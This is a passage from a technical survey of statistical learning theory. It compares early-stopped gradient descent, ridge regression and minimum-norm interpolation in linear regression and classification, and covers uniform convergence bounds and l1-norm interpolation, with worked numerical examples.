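Wu and colleagues largely settled the question about fixed signals, though with a less explicit constant. They combine their upper bound for gradient descent, which is the ridge bound with 1/t in place of ρ, with earlier proofs that ridge can do no better than that bound, up to a constant. For problems with independent coordinates, they show that for every sample size and every penalty ρ ≥ 0, some stopping time gives gradient descent at most c times the excess risk of ridge. The theorem also covers minimum-norm interpolation (ρ = 0), but that case is trivial because gradient descent reaches the same fit if it is never stopped.

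The right stopping time is usually 1/ρ. But when the penalty is so small that ridge's error from fitting noise reaches a fixed fraction of σ², Wu and colleagues stop at t = 0 and predict zero everywhere. The excess risk is then the whole signal variance, which is still within a constant factor of ridge's excess risk if the signal variance is at most b times σ². The constant c therefore grows with b, and the guarantee is weak for problems with almost no noise. The proof also averages over random signs of the true coefficients, which Wu and colleagues regard as a technical convenience.

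Ridge has no matching guarantee. Take λ_i = i^(−2) once more, with θ*_1 = 1, no signal in any other direction, and σ = 1. If one treats the sample eigenvalues as equal to the true ones, the lowest excess risks are:

| n | Interpolation | Best ridge penalty | Best stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 | 0.000021 | 0.0000025 |

Ridge has 2.6 times the excess risk of gradient flow at n = 1,000 and about 8 times at n = 1,000,000. At n = 1,000, ridge with its best penalty, about 0.033, fits 97% of the first direction and 23% of the tenth. Gradient flow stopped at its best time, about 4.5, fits 99% of the first and 4% of the tenth. Saturation therefore appears on a single, very simple problem as well as in worst-case rates.

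### Why ridge can still win

Ridge regression is better than early-stopped gradient descent on some problems. Under the isotropic prior, ridge with ρ = σ²p/(nτ²), where τ² is the expected squared length of θ*, has the lowest expected risk of any method when the signal and noise are Gaussian. Even when they are not, no stopping time can beat it. *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) shows that no stopping time equals it either, apart from degenerate cases such as all the positive sample eigenvalues being the same. As in the random-label model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, this is because ridge has the ideal filter and no single stopping time reproduces it in every direction.

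This does not contradict the theorem of Wu and colleagues, which allows ridge to have lower risk by up to a constant factor. Ali and colleagues showed that, under the isotropic prior, gradient descent with the best stopping time has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of ridge with the best penalty. In their simulation the ratio was 1.004. Gradient descent's advantage in the table above, by contrast, keeps growing with n.

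The best method depends on which directions contain most of the signal. Ali and colleagues point out that gradient flow at time t is also an ideal estimator, but for a different prior, under which the average squared coefficient is proportional to (e^(ts) − 1)/s. Under this prior, the average squared coefficient in a direction with ts = 5 is about 30 times as large as in the weakest directions. Gradient flow therefore suits signals that are mostly in the strong directions.

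For the isotropic case, Stark and Steinberger conclude that if the training loss includes a penalty at least as large as the ideal one, and the steps are small enough, every step of gradient descent lowers the risk until it reaches that of ridge. Early stopping therefore has no benefit. They also estimate the ideal penalty by estimating σ² and τ² from the data, which takes about as much computation as one ridge fit, instead of one fit per candidate penalty. The steady decline in risk depends on the prior, though, and can fail if the signal lies along the leading sample eigenvector.

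### The bias that stopping cannot remove

Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound for gradient descent, assuming steps small enough that training does not oscillate. Up to a constant, its expected excess risk at stopping time t is at least

(bias of the interpolator) + (variance of ridge regression with ρ = 1/t),

with the variance capped at σ². Stopping early can reduce the second term but not the first. It follows that if the interpolator's bias already exceeds its variance, no stopping time can improve on interpolation by more than a constant factor.

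An example from the same paper shows where this bias comes from. One direction has eigenvalue n^(−0.9) and holds the whole signal, with coefficient n^0.45, so the signal variance is 1. At least n² other directions share a total eigenvalue of about 1 equally among them. At n = 10,000, with 10^8 weak directions, the strong eigenvalue is 0.00025, the true coefficient is 63 and the implicit ridge is 1/n = 0.0001. Fitting the noise costs almost nothing here, since the interpolator's variance is about 0.00015σ². But the interpolator recovers only

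0.00025/(0.00025 + 0.0001) ≈ 72%

of the coefficient. The missing 28% adds a bias of 0.28², or about 0.08.

Gradient descent recovers only 72% of the strong coefficient because it fits each training label with two parts of the input at once. One is the strong coordinate, which carries the signal. The other is the input's tail, its component in the weak directions, which is nearly orthogonal to every other input's tail and so can fit that example's label with little effect on the others. By the time the strong coefficient reaches 72% of its true value, the tails account for the remaining 28% of every label, so the training errors and the gradient are zero. A new input's tail is nearly orthogonal to all the training tails, so it adds almost nothing to the prediction, which falls 28% short. Stopping sooner leaves the strong coefficient further below 72%.

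The floor falls only like n^(−0.2), and it is present even when the labels contain no noise.

### One pass through the data

One-pass stochastic gradient descent avoids this trap. It uses each training example once, changing θ by −η_i(x_i·θ − y_i)x_i at example i, where η_i is the step size. The tags from earlier examples barely help it predict the label of a new one, so the error on new examples does not vanish until the strong coefficient is right. On average, each step removes a fraction η_iλ_1 of the remaining error in that coefficient, with no positive level at which the average error stops shrinking.

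Wu and colleagues analyse a schedule that starts with a step size of 1/(4Σλ_i) and halves it about ln n times. They prove that, in the example above, this schedule gives an excess risk of order (ln n)/n, whereas ordinary gradient descent has an excess risk at least of order n^(−0.2), no matter when it is stopped.

These are statements about very large n, and the numbers at 10,000 examples look quite different. The scheduled step sizes add up to only about 543, so the bias is still e^(−2 × 0.00025 × 543) ≈ 0.76, far worse than 0.08. By the same calculation, the schedule would not overtake gradient descent until n is around 10^30. The culprit is the cautious schedule. With Gaussian inputs and a constant step size of 1, the steps add up to 10,000 and the bias is e^(−5) ≈ 0.007. For σ = 1, the comparison at n = 10,000 comes out as follows:

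| Method | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best stopping time | 0.08 |
| Interpolation, or the best ridge penalty of zero or more | 0.08 |
| Ridge regression with ρ = −0.00008 | 0.008 |
| One-pass stochastic gradient descent, halving schedule | 0.76 |
| One-pass stochastic gradient descent, constant step size 1 | 0.007 |

A negative ridge penalty also gets below the floor, because it cancels most of the implicit ridge. The theorem that gradient descent matches ridge regression covers only nonnegative penalties. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it extends to negative penalties if gradient descent is allowed larger steps, which make the iterates oscillate while the training error still falls.

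### Which spectra favour which method

Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, does worse in this example because the spectrum is benign. The many weak directions that spread the noise harmlessly also absorb part of the signal. To rule out such cases, Wu and colleagues require that, for every threshold μ, the eigenvalues below μ add up to at most a constant times μ times the number of eigenvalues above μ. Power laws satisfy this condition with the constant 1/(a−1), and exponentially decaying eigenvalues also satisfy it. The critical spectrum and the earlier spiked spectrum violate it. In the spiked spectrum, at μ = 0.0001, the eigenvalues below μ add up to 10,000μ and only one eigenvalue is above μ.

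Under the condition, and with a bounded ratio of signal to noise, gradient descent at a suitable stopping time has an excess risk at most a constant factor larger than that of one-pass stochastic gradient descent. It can be much better, because one pass allows only n steps, which keeps the effective ridge of the stochastic method above roughly (ln n)/n. That is too high to learn a signal that extends far into the small eigenvalues. With a = 2 and r = 1/8, for instance, the stochastic method's excess risk falls no faster than about n^(−1/4) in the worst case, compared with n^(−1/3) for gradient descent.

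An upper bound on the eigenvalues does not exclude the cases where gradient descent does badly. A variant of the hard example satisfies λ_i ≤ C·i^(−a) with a = 1.1, yet on it gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order n^(−1/2), while stochastic gradient descent has about 1/n. Gradient descent is nevertheless minimax optimal over the class of problems that satisfy this bound.

On less extreme problems, the methods can have similar risk. In one simulation in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (2020), the risk of stochastic gradient descent was at most 1.72 times that of ridge along the whole path.

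Stochastic gradient descent could also make several passes over the data, visiting every example once in each. Stopping this method after the first pass gives one-pass stochastic gradient descent, and shrinking its steps towards zero gives gradient flow. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it can beat the better of those two. The order of visits matters, because drawing examples at random with replacement does no better than ordinary gradient descent, according to earlier work they cite.

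### How selective stopping can be

The speed at which gradient descent fits a direction depends only on that direction's sample eigenvalue, so when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, no stopping time can fit one direction without the other. Cheng derived how the sample eigenvalues are distributed when the true spectrum is fixed and n grows. For a power-law spectrum they stay spread out at every sample size, but for a critical spectrum all but a vanishing fraction cluster around a common value, with a relative spread that shrinks like 1/ln n.

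In the limiting distributions, the middle half of the sample eigenvalues covers about a tenfold range for the power law λ_i = i^(−2). For the critical spectrum λ_i = 1/(i(1 + ln i)²), it covers a factor of roughly 1.6 at n = 1,000 and 1.3 at n = 1,000,000, though these two figures are rough because convergence to the limit is slow. If gradient flow is stopped when it has fitted 63% of a direction at the upper end of the range, then with 1,000 examples it has fitted 9% of a direction at the lower end for the power law and about 47% for the critical spectrum.

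On a critical spectrum, early stopping can still separate the strongest directions, because their sample eigenvalues are clearly larger than the rest. The remaining sample eigenvalues cluster around a common value of approximately Σ_(i>n) λ_i / n, the implicit ridge for k = n, so stopping shrinks their directions by similar amounts. They cluster because the tail's part of XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, which is also what makes interpolation benign. Early stopping is therefore least selective on the spectra where fitting the noise does the least damage.

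When the eigenvalues of the input covariance are spread out, training for too long can hide a signal that was already learned, which is a larger effect than a gradual rise in variance. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a model in which the learned weights form a matrix and a learned signal appears as one eigenvalue of that matrix, separate from the rest. Depending on the strength of the signal and how uneven the input variances are, this eigenvalue may never appear, may appear and stay, or may appear only for a while. In the last case, the signal emerges early through the high-variance directions, then is hidden again as the slower, low-variance directions fit noise. The estimate is most closely aligned with the truth at some point while the eigenvalue is separate, and that is the best time to stop. The model does not reproduce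 the spectra of fully trained deep networks.

### Best stopping times from exact risk curves

The bounds of Wu and colleagues contain unspecified constants, so they don't determine whether early stopping raises or lowers the risk by 10%. Cheng derived formulas for gradient flow that do determine this, under the same kind of assumptions about the inputs as the earlier ridge formulas.

Each true direction overlaps with many sample directions, and part of it lies outside the span of the training inputs. Let L_j(t) be the average of e^(−ts) over these overlaps, with s = 0 for the part outside the span. This is the fraction of direction j that gradient flow has not yet fitted at time t. The variance is

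(σ²/n) Σ λ_j ∫_0^t [L_j(u) − L_j(u+t)] du,

and the bias is Σ λ_jθ*_j² L_j(t)² plus a term for signal that leaks from one direction into others. If the sample eigenvectors and eigenvalues matched the true ones, L_j(t) would be e^(−tλ_j), and the variance would reduce to (σ²/n) Σ (1 − e^(−tλ_j))², the simpler expression behind the earlier worked examples.

The exact version differs most late in training. As t grows, L_j(t) tends to κ/(λ_j + κ) instead of zero, where κ is the ridge from the sharper risk formula. In the hard example this limit is 0.28, the part of the signal that no stopping time recovers. The rate of change of the variance is

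(2σ²/n) Σ λ_j [L_j(t) − L_j(2t)],

which is never negative because L_j falls over time. A finite best stopping time has to come where this increase exactly offsets the fall in the bias. But the two curves can balance at more than one time, or at none, in which case one should train to the end.

Cheng evaluated the formulas for two power laws and two critical spectra, with 64 to 512 examples and most of the signal near either the 16th or the 24th direction. The formulas closely matched averages over 400 simulated datasets. The best stopping time depended on the spectrum, the sample size and the position of the signal. For λ_i = i^(−1.05), it was infinite at every sample size in this range, so stopping early did not help.

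The noise in that experiment was low, about 3% or 8% of the signal variance on this spectrum, depending on the signal's position. The implicit ridge is also large, because the eigenvalues fall so slowly that, with 512 examples, those beyond the 512th still add up to about 15. The interpolator therefore shrinks the signal more than such weak noise requires, and further training brings the estimate closer to the truth.

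With enough data, early stopping must outperform interpolation even on this spectrum, because the interpolator's excess risk tends to 0.05σ², whereas with a well-chosen stopping time the excess risk tends to zero. Cheng's formulas indicate that the best choice switches from interpolation to early stopping at some sample size above 512. The best stopping time may also jump before then as n changes, so a jump does not always mean that interpolation is no longer the best choice.

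## Whether the answer differs for classification

Interpolation can look much better in binary classification than in regression, because a classifier uses only the sign of its prediction. Squared error also penalises predictions that are too small in magnitude, which is the main fault of an interpolator with a large implicit ridge. Flipped labels can still do harm, however, and the case for early stopping is in some respects stronger than in regression when a classifier minimises the logistic loss, as most do.

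### A small prediction can have the right sign

Suppose the true class is the sign of x·θ*, where θ* lies along a single direction and x·θ* has variance 1. An estimator keeps a share g of this signal and adds noise of standard deviation τ from the other directions. For Gaussian inputs, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, give exact formulas for both measures:

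squared error = (1 − g)² + τ², error rate = arctan(τ/g)/π.

If the estimator keeps a tenth of the signal and adds noise with standard deviation 0.01, its squared error is 0.81, only slightly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Yet it misclassifies only 3.2% of inputs, those where the signal is weak enough for the noise to reverse its sign. Multiplying every prediction by ten would reduce the squared error to 0.01 without changing any classification.

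A squared error of 0.01 guarantees a classification error rate of at most 3.2%, but squared error can be large even when the classification error rate is low.

Muthukumar and colleagues show that interpolators can behave like this estimator. Their theorem covers minimum-norm interpolation with Gaussian features and a two-level spectrum, with all the signal in the strong directions. There are far more than n weak directions, so fitting noise is harmless and regression can fail only through shrinkage. Let h be the strong eigenvalue divided by the implicit ridge. The interpolator keeps about h/(1+h) of the signal and adds noise of order √(n/p). As n grows, there are three cases:

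- if h goes to infinity, regression and classification both succeed;
- if h goes to zero but h√(p/n) goes to infinity, the squared error tends to that of the zero predictor, while the error rate goes to zero;
- if h√(p/n) goes to zero, both fail, and the error rate tends to 50%.

For example, take n = 10,000 and a hundred million weak directions with eigenvalue 1, which makes the implicit ridge 10,000. With one strong direction and no flipped labels, the interpolator's approximate errors are:

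| Strong eigenvalue | Signal kept | Squared error, real-valued labels | Error rate, ±1 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 1,111 | 10% | 0.81 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 47% |

The third row is close to the opening example. Its error rate is slightly higher because a ±1 label carries less information than the real number it is derived from.

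Flipping a fraction ν of the labels multiplies the surviving signal by 1 − 2ν. This does not change the three cases as long as ν is fixed and below one half. In the third row, flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 3.7% to about 4.8%.

An interpolator's error harms classification much more when it comes from noise. With λ_i = i^(−2), the interpolator eventually retains the whole signal, but the noise never vanishes. For ±1 labels, this noise includes the 36% of label variance that no linear function can explain. By the sharper risk formula, the interpolator misclassifies about 21% of inputs even when no labels are flipped. Muthukumar and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to kernels, whose features can depend on one another in complex ways.

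### When the maximum-margin classifier is the least-squares interpolator

The maximum-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine, is the θ of smallest norm for which y_i x_i·θ ≥ 1 for every training example. It puts every example on the correct side of the boundary and keeps the nearest examples as far from it as possible. Examples with y_i x_i·θ = 1 are called support vectors. If every example is a support vector, then x_i·θ = y_i for all i, and the classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels.

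Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n when the features are Gaussian and

Σλ_i ≥ 72(n√(ln n)·√(Σλ_i²) + n√n·ln n·λ_1 + 1).

For equal eigenvalues, a sharper version requires only p > 10n·ln n + n − 1, or about 70,000 features for 1,000 examples.

The general condition implies that r_0 is at least 72n^1.5 ln n, whereas the theorem on benign overfitting in regression needs r_0 to be small compared with n. At n = 1,000, the implicit ridge is then more than 15,000 times the largest eigenvalue, so the interpolator keeps less than 0.01% of any signal. Classification can still succeed, but with these constants an error rate near 4% would require more than 10^13 features.

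In practice, the two solutions coincide well before the condition is met. In a simulation with 529 examples and 12,167 features, every example became a support vector for some spectra that were far from satisfying the condition. Where the solutions differed, the two classifiers still had very similar error rates.

### Flipped labels and irrelevant variables

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, analyse the maximum-margin classifier directly. In their model, the two classes form clusters centred at μ and −μ, with independent subgaussian variation around the centres after a rotation. An adversary may corrupt a small share ν of the labels and can choose which ones. If p is at least of order n² log n and n‖μ‖², and ‖μ‖² is at least of order log n, then with high probability the classifier's error rate on new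 noisy labels is at most

ν + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p).

When the adversary flips labels at random with probability ν, no classifier can have an error rate below ν, so only the exponential term can be avoided. That term vanishes if ‖μ‖ grows faster than p^(1/4). Suppose s of the p variables are relevant, and each shifts by the same fixed amount between the classes. Then ‖μ‖⁴ is of order s², and the classifier succeeds once s is much larger than √p. According to earlier work that Chatterji and Long cite, learning from a fixed number of examples is impossible when s is of order √p or smaller, even without flipped labels.

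The classifier uses the irrelevant variables to fit the flipped labels, much as regression uses the weak directions to fit noise. But too many irrelevant variables outweigh the relevant ones, and the bound worsens as p grows with μ fixed. In simulations with 100 examples, the error rate likewise fell as p rose beyond n and later rose again. One limitation of the bound is that its exponent does not improve with more examples when p and μ are fixed.

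Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification*, point out that Chatterji and Long's assumptions make every example a support vector, so that theorem also applies to the least-squares interpolator. They study this interpolator and ridge regression in a similar cluster model with more general covariances. If the centres are far apart and some labels are flipped, their guarantee no longer depends on μ, and the conditions for benign overfitting are the same as in regression. They do not prove a matching bound in the other direction for flipped labels.

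They also found that a classifier can be highly accurate when μ lies entirely in the weak directions, because μ is part of the inputs, whereas regression loses a signal confined to those directions. They show that, without flipped labels, raising the penalty brings no significant gain once the tail has a large effective rank.

### What happens if logistic training never stops

The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−y x·θ)). When some θ classifies every training example correctly, which is almost always possible if p ≥ n, doubling that θ lowers the loss on all of them. Under gradient descent, the norm of θ therefore grows without bound while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, a result from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). With squared error, gradient descent instead converges to a finite interpolator.

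*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares points on this path with its limit. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·θ*)), so even the best classifier makes mistakes. The paper gives separate results for three measures.

**Logistic risk** is the expected logistic loss on a new example. With a suitable stopping time, the excess logistic risk goes to zero for every problem of this kind with finite signal variance. If θ* has finite norm and λ_i = i^(−a), this excess risk falls as n^(−a/(1+a)) up to logarithmic factors, the same rate found for regression with r = 1/2. Without stopping, the risk goes to infinity, because the loss on a misclassified example is about |x·θ|, which grows with the norm of θ.

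**Calibration error** is the mean squared gap between predicted and true probabilities. It goes to zero for the stopped estimate but stays above a positive constant in the limit, because the predicted probabilities all approach 0 or 1. A patient with a 70% chance of an illness would get a prediction near 0% or 100%. This theorem applies to any sequence whose norm diverges while its direction converges, even if the direction is exactly right. The problem is therefore the length of θ, and rescaling the limiting direction to a finite length would at least make the logistic risk finite.

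**Error rate** depends only on the estimate's direction, not its length. The early-stopped estimate's excess error goes to zero, and under weak conditions the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially as the target excess error shrinks. For a signal confined to a few directions and p of order n ln n, Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every classifier that fits all the labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, so a small excess error takes exponentially many examples. For the maximum-margin classifier in particular, they conjecture that the excess error stays above a positive constant, especially when the eigenvalues fall fast.

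The stopping time depends on θ*, so these guarantees apply to a perfectly tuned method. A ridge penalty can replace early stopping. With the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² and λ = 1/t, the ridge solution's direction is always within 45 degrees of gradient descent's at time t. Paik and colleagues also found that the two paths' prediction risks agreed closely in simulations of logistic regression.

### How many examples clusters with flipped labels require

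Wu and colleagues left open whether any other method could do better than early stopping. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, answer this question for two Gaussian clusters with centres ±μ, the same covariance C, and labels flipped with a fixed probability below one half. The best classifier is linear, with θ* = C⁻¹μ. Flipping the labels makes the logistic model wrong, because no input then has a label probability near 0 or 1.

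They stop gradient descent when the norm of its iterate first reaches 4‖θ*‖. The excess error is then of order n^(−a/(a+1)) for eigenvalues that fall like i^(−a) with a > 1, and of order (ln n)/n for eigenvalues that fall exponentially. They also prove that for any method, linear or not, some centre of bounded size makes the excess error at least this large, up to a constant, so stopped gradient descent is minimax optimal in both cases.

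Part of the difficulty was turning a bound on logistic risk into a bound on the error rate. The general inequality involves a square root, so an excess logistic risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess error is below about 0.14. Buna and colleagues show that near the best linear classifier, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess logistic risk, which preserves the fast rate.

They prove that every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order n/p, provided p is at least a large enough multiple of n. A classifier that uses only the signal direction gets a fixed share of the training labels wrong by a clear margin. To fit those labels too, it must also put weight on directions with no signal. Each unit of that weight can correct that many examples by a margin of order √(p/n) at most, so the classifier needs enough of it to tilt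 away from θ* by an angle of at least order √(n/p). The excess error grows with the square of that angle.

How large the gap is depends on how p grows with n. Ignoring constants, the bound implies:

| Number of parameters p | Excess error of any interpolator, at least | Examples needed for excess error δ, at least |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to n | a constant | no number is enough for small δ |
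| n ln n | 1/ln n | e^(1/δ) |
| n² | 1/n | 1/δ |

With a = 2, stopped gradient descent needs about δ^(−3/2) examples, or about 90 for δ = 0.05. When p = n ln n, interpolation needs nearly 500 million for the same δ, and the gap is exponential. When p = n², the lower bound for interpolation is smaller than the number stopped gradient descent needs, so that bound does not establish a gap.

Interpolation may still perform poorly at p = n². The bound applies to the best of all interpolators and ignores the spectrum, so the maximum-margin classifier may do much worse. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error along the gradient descent path fell and then rose as the fit approached interpolation. This happened both when the eigenvalues λ_i decayed as i^(−2) and when they decayed exponentially. The stopping rule requires knowing ‖θ*‖, and Buna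 and colleagues leave a rule based on the data to future work.

### Where the two sides disagree

There is no dispute about logistic risk and calibration. The positive theorems for maximum-margin classifiers cover only the error rate, and they give no reason to expect usable probabilities from logistic regression trained without early stopping. Anyone who needs probabilities has to stop early, add a penalty or recalibrate the predictions afterwards.

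The disagreement is about error rate, and much of it arises because the papers study different problems. Chatterji and Long require p to be at least of order n² log n, and in that regime the lower bound of Buna and colleagues is at most of order 1/(n log n). Chatterji and Long's examples with Gaussian clusters also have eigenvalues within a constant factor of one another, whereas the optimality result for early stopping assumes fast eigenvalue decay. Wu and colleagues state that their results do not contradict the earlier work on benign overfitting.

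Label noise does not always make early stopping the better choice for classification. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's random-label model, some kernels reach their lowest error rate at interpolation. It is still unknown how much stopping improves on the maximum-margin classifier's error rate when p is far above n ln n and the eigenvalues decay quickly. The existing lower bound is weak there, and Chatterji and Long's guarantee does not apply.

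## Uniform convergence bounds and interpolation under other norms

Most of the proofs so far start from a formula for one predictor and compute its error. Statistical learning theory usually takes a route that needs no formula. It bounds the gap between training and test error for every predictor in a class at once, so the bound also covers whichever predictor the algorithm picks. The technical name for this is uniform convergence. With L(θ) for the test error, noise included, and L̂(θ) for the training error, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

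|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ u for every θ in the class.

An interpolator has training error L̂ = 0, and if it overfits benignly, its test error is close to σ². The gap between the two is then about σ², so a bound u on this gap must be almost exactly σ² to prove consistency, but most bounds of this kind have loose constants. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) mentions an existing bound of the right form whose proven constant was 200,000·log³ n.

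### What the negative results exclude

Besides having loose constants, uniform convergence bounds can grow with the sample size n while the test error falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on growing subsets of MNIST. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two published bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68 because the norms of the weights grew with n. Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a linear classifier for which uniform convergence fails however small the hypothesis class is.

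In their example, a few signal coordinates fully determine the label, and about p further coordinates contain only noise, with a total variance of 32. Training takes one gradient step per example. The margin is the classifier's output times the true label, so it is positive when the classifier is correct. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the margin and the noise coordinates contribute about ±32√(n/p), which is ±1 if p = 1,000n, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise coordinates contribute a further 32, because the weights include that input. Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set changes this 32 to −32 and the margin to about −28, so the same classifier gets every example wrong.

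The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original, so any collection of typical training sets must include some sets together with their reversals. A bound that holds for the whole collection must allow for a classifier with test error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed set. No two-sided bound can therefore be useful, even for a class that contains only the classifiers the algorithm produces on typical data. The argument does not rule out one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the test error can exceed the training error, though Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques bound both sides.

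Zhou and colleagues extended the construction to regression with noisy labels, in a problem where the minimum-norm interpolator is consistent. Flipping the signs of the weak coordinates makes the interpolator fit −ε_i where the label contains +ε_i. Its error is 4σ² on the flipped dataset and σ² on test data, so no two-sided bound can fall below 3σ². They also point out that this example is a good predictor with high error on one dataset, whereas a guarantee of good predictions has to rule out bad predictors with low training error.

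Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, address guarantees of good predictions directly. They consider any function of the learned predictor, the sample size and δ that

- bounds the excess risk with probability at least 1 − δ;
- is valid for every distribution whose inputs and labels are subgaussian on a fixed scale;
- rises by at most a constant factor when the sample size doubles and the predictor stays the same.

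For every such function, they find problems with Gaussian inputs on which the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of order 1/√n or less, yet for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2. This holds whether the bound comes from uniform convergence or another argument.

The proof compares two data sources. One is a benign Gaussian problem, in which a new input never coincides with a training input. The other draws its inputs from a fixed list whose length is a multiple of n. A test input then often matches a training input, where the interpolator repeats the noisy label, so the excess risk stays above a constant. Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels does not change the interpolator, and after this step the training sets from both sources look the same. One therefore cannot identify the source from the learned predictor, so a bound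 that is valid for both sources must be large for both.

### Bounding only the interpolators

Zhou and colleagues proposed applying uniform convergence only to predictors that have zero training error and a norm of at most B. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, made this work for Gaussian data in general. In terms of the implicit ridge ρ̃ = Σ_(i>k) λ_i / n, they prove that, with high probability, every interpolator with norm at most B satisfies

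L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)·B²ρ̃,

provided B is at least ‖θ*‖. The correction γ is small when k is much smaller than n and both n and r_k are large.

The proof uses a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, which replaces the random matrix X with a single random vector h distributed like one input. In the simplified problem, θ can interpolate only if

(h·(θ − θ*))² ≥ n·L(θ), approximately.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds L(θ) by about B²‖h‖²/n, and ‖h‖² is close to the sum of the eigenvalues. A separate argument for the k strong directions reduces this sum to the sum over the tail eigenvalues.

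It remains to find how large B must be for the ball to contain an interpolator. Koehler and colleagues show that

‖θ̂‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖ + (1 + γ′)·σ/√ρ̃,

where γ′ is small if n/R_k is small as well. The second term is the cost of fitting each noise value ε_i with the tail of its own training input, as in the linear worked example. Each fit adds about ε_i²/(nρ̃) to the squared norm, and the n additions sum to about σ²/ρ̃.

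Putting this norm in place of B gives, up to the small corrections,

L(θ̂) ≤ (σ + ‖θ*‖√ρ̃)².

The test error therefore tends to σ² if k/n, n/R_k and ‖θ*‖²ρ̃ all go to zero. These are essentially the conditions of the original benign overfitting theorem, but slightly weaker, because only the tail eigenvalues enter ρ̃.

The result is less precise than the direct calculation. In the linear worked example, with n = 100, ρ̃ = 0.1 and σ = θ*_1 = 1, the last formula gives 1.73, but the test error is about 1.03. Most of the slack comes from the bound on the norm, which is 4.2 when the true norm is about 3.3. With the true norm, B²ρ̃ is 1.09. The theorem's proven constants are also so large that it formally requires more than 10,000 examples, even with a single strong direction.

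The bound also covers interpolators other than the minimum-norm one. If training ends at an interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum, its test error is at most about 1.21σ² on a benign problem. For the example in their paper, Zhou and colleagues showed that the worst interpolator of that norm has test error this large.

Koehler and colleagues explain why their result does not conflict with Bartlett and Long's. The bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out cannot depend on the training error or the noise level, while the bound of Koehler and colleagues applies only when the training error is zero. It also requires Gaussian inputs, so it need not hold for the data distribution that produces repeated inputs.

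Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, such as a predictor fitted to the same inputs with modified label noise, and bound the interpolator's risk in terms of the surrogate's. This also recovers consistency, but Koehler and colleagues observe that it gives no information about other interpolators with a small norm. How much either approach explains is partly a matter of viewpoint. Zhou and colleagues concede that a one-sided uniform bound for some class follows automatically once a predictor is known to be consistent.

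### Minimising the ℓ1 norm instead

Koehler and colleagues' argument works for any norm if one measures the tail of an input by the dual norm, the largest value of x·θ over all θ of norm 1. For the ℓ1 norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate. With m weak coordinates of equal variance, its square is about 2 ln m times that variance, so the counterpart of the effective rank is about 2 ln m, compared with m for the Euclidean norm. Their condition for consistency requires this counterpart to be much larger than n, so m must grow faster than exponentially in n.

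Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ_1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, showed that far fewer coordinates are enough. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and a sparse θ*, meaning one with few nonzero coefficients, the excess risk is

σ²/ln(p/n),

with a relative error that vanishes as p/n grows. This holds for p from order n·ln² n up to roughly e^(n^(1/5)), and it disproved a conjecture that ℓ1 interpolation of noisy labels is inconsistent. The general bound misses it because it treats h·θ as if it could always equal the ℓ1 norm of θ times the largest coordinate of h. For p = n², that would leave an error of order σ² at every sample size.

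The logarithm arises because the ℓ1 interpolator fits the noise using only some of the coordinates. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recall that with Gaussian inputs it has exactly n nonzero coefficients, however large p is. Fitting pure noise requires an ℓ1 norm of about σ√(n/(2 ln(p/n))). If the n coefficients were equal in size, their squares would sum to σ²/(2 ln(p/n)). Their sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which doubles the sum and gives the rate above, σ²/ln(p/n).

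With n = 400, p = 20,000 and σ = 1, fitting noise adds about 0.26 to the excess risk of the ℓ1 interpolator and about 0.02 to that of the Euclidean one. Halving the ℓ1 interpolator's noise term would take a million parameters. But if the signal is a single coefficient of 1, the Euclidean interpolator loses 98% of it and has a total excess risk of about 1, while the ℓ1 interpolator's total stays near 0.26. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bias towards the right structure and sensitivity to noise.

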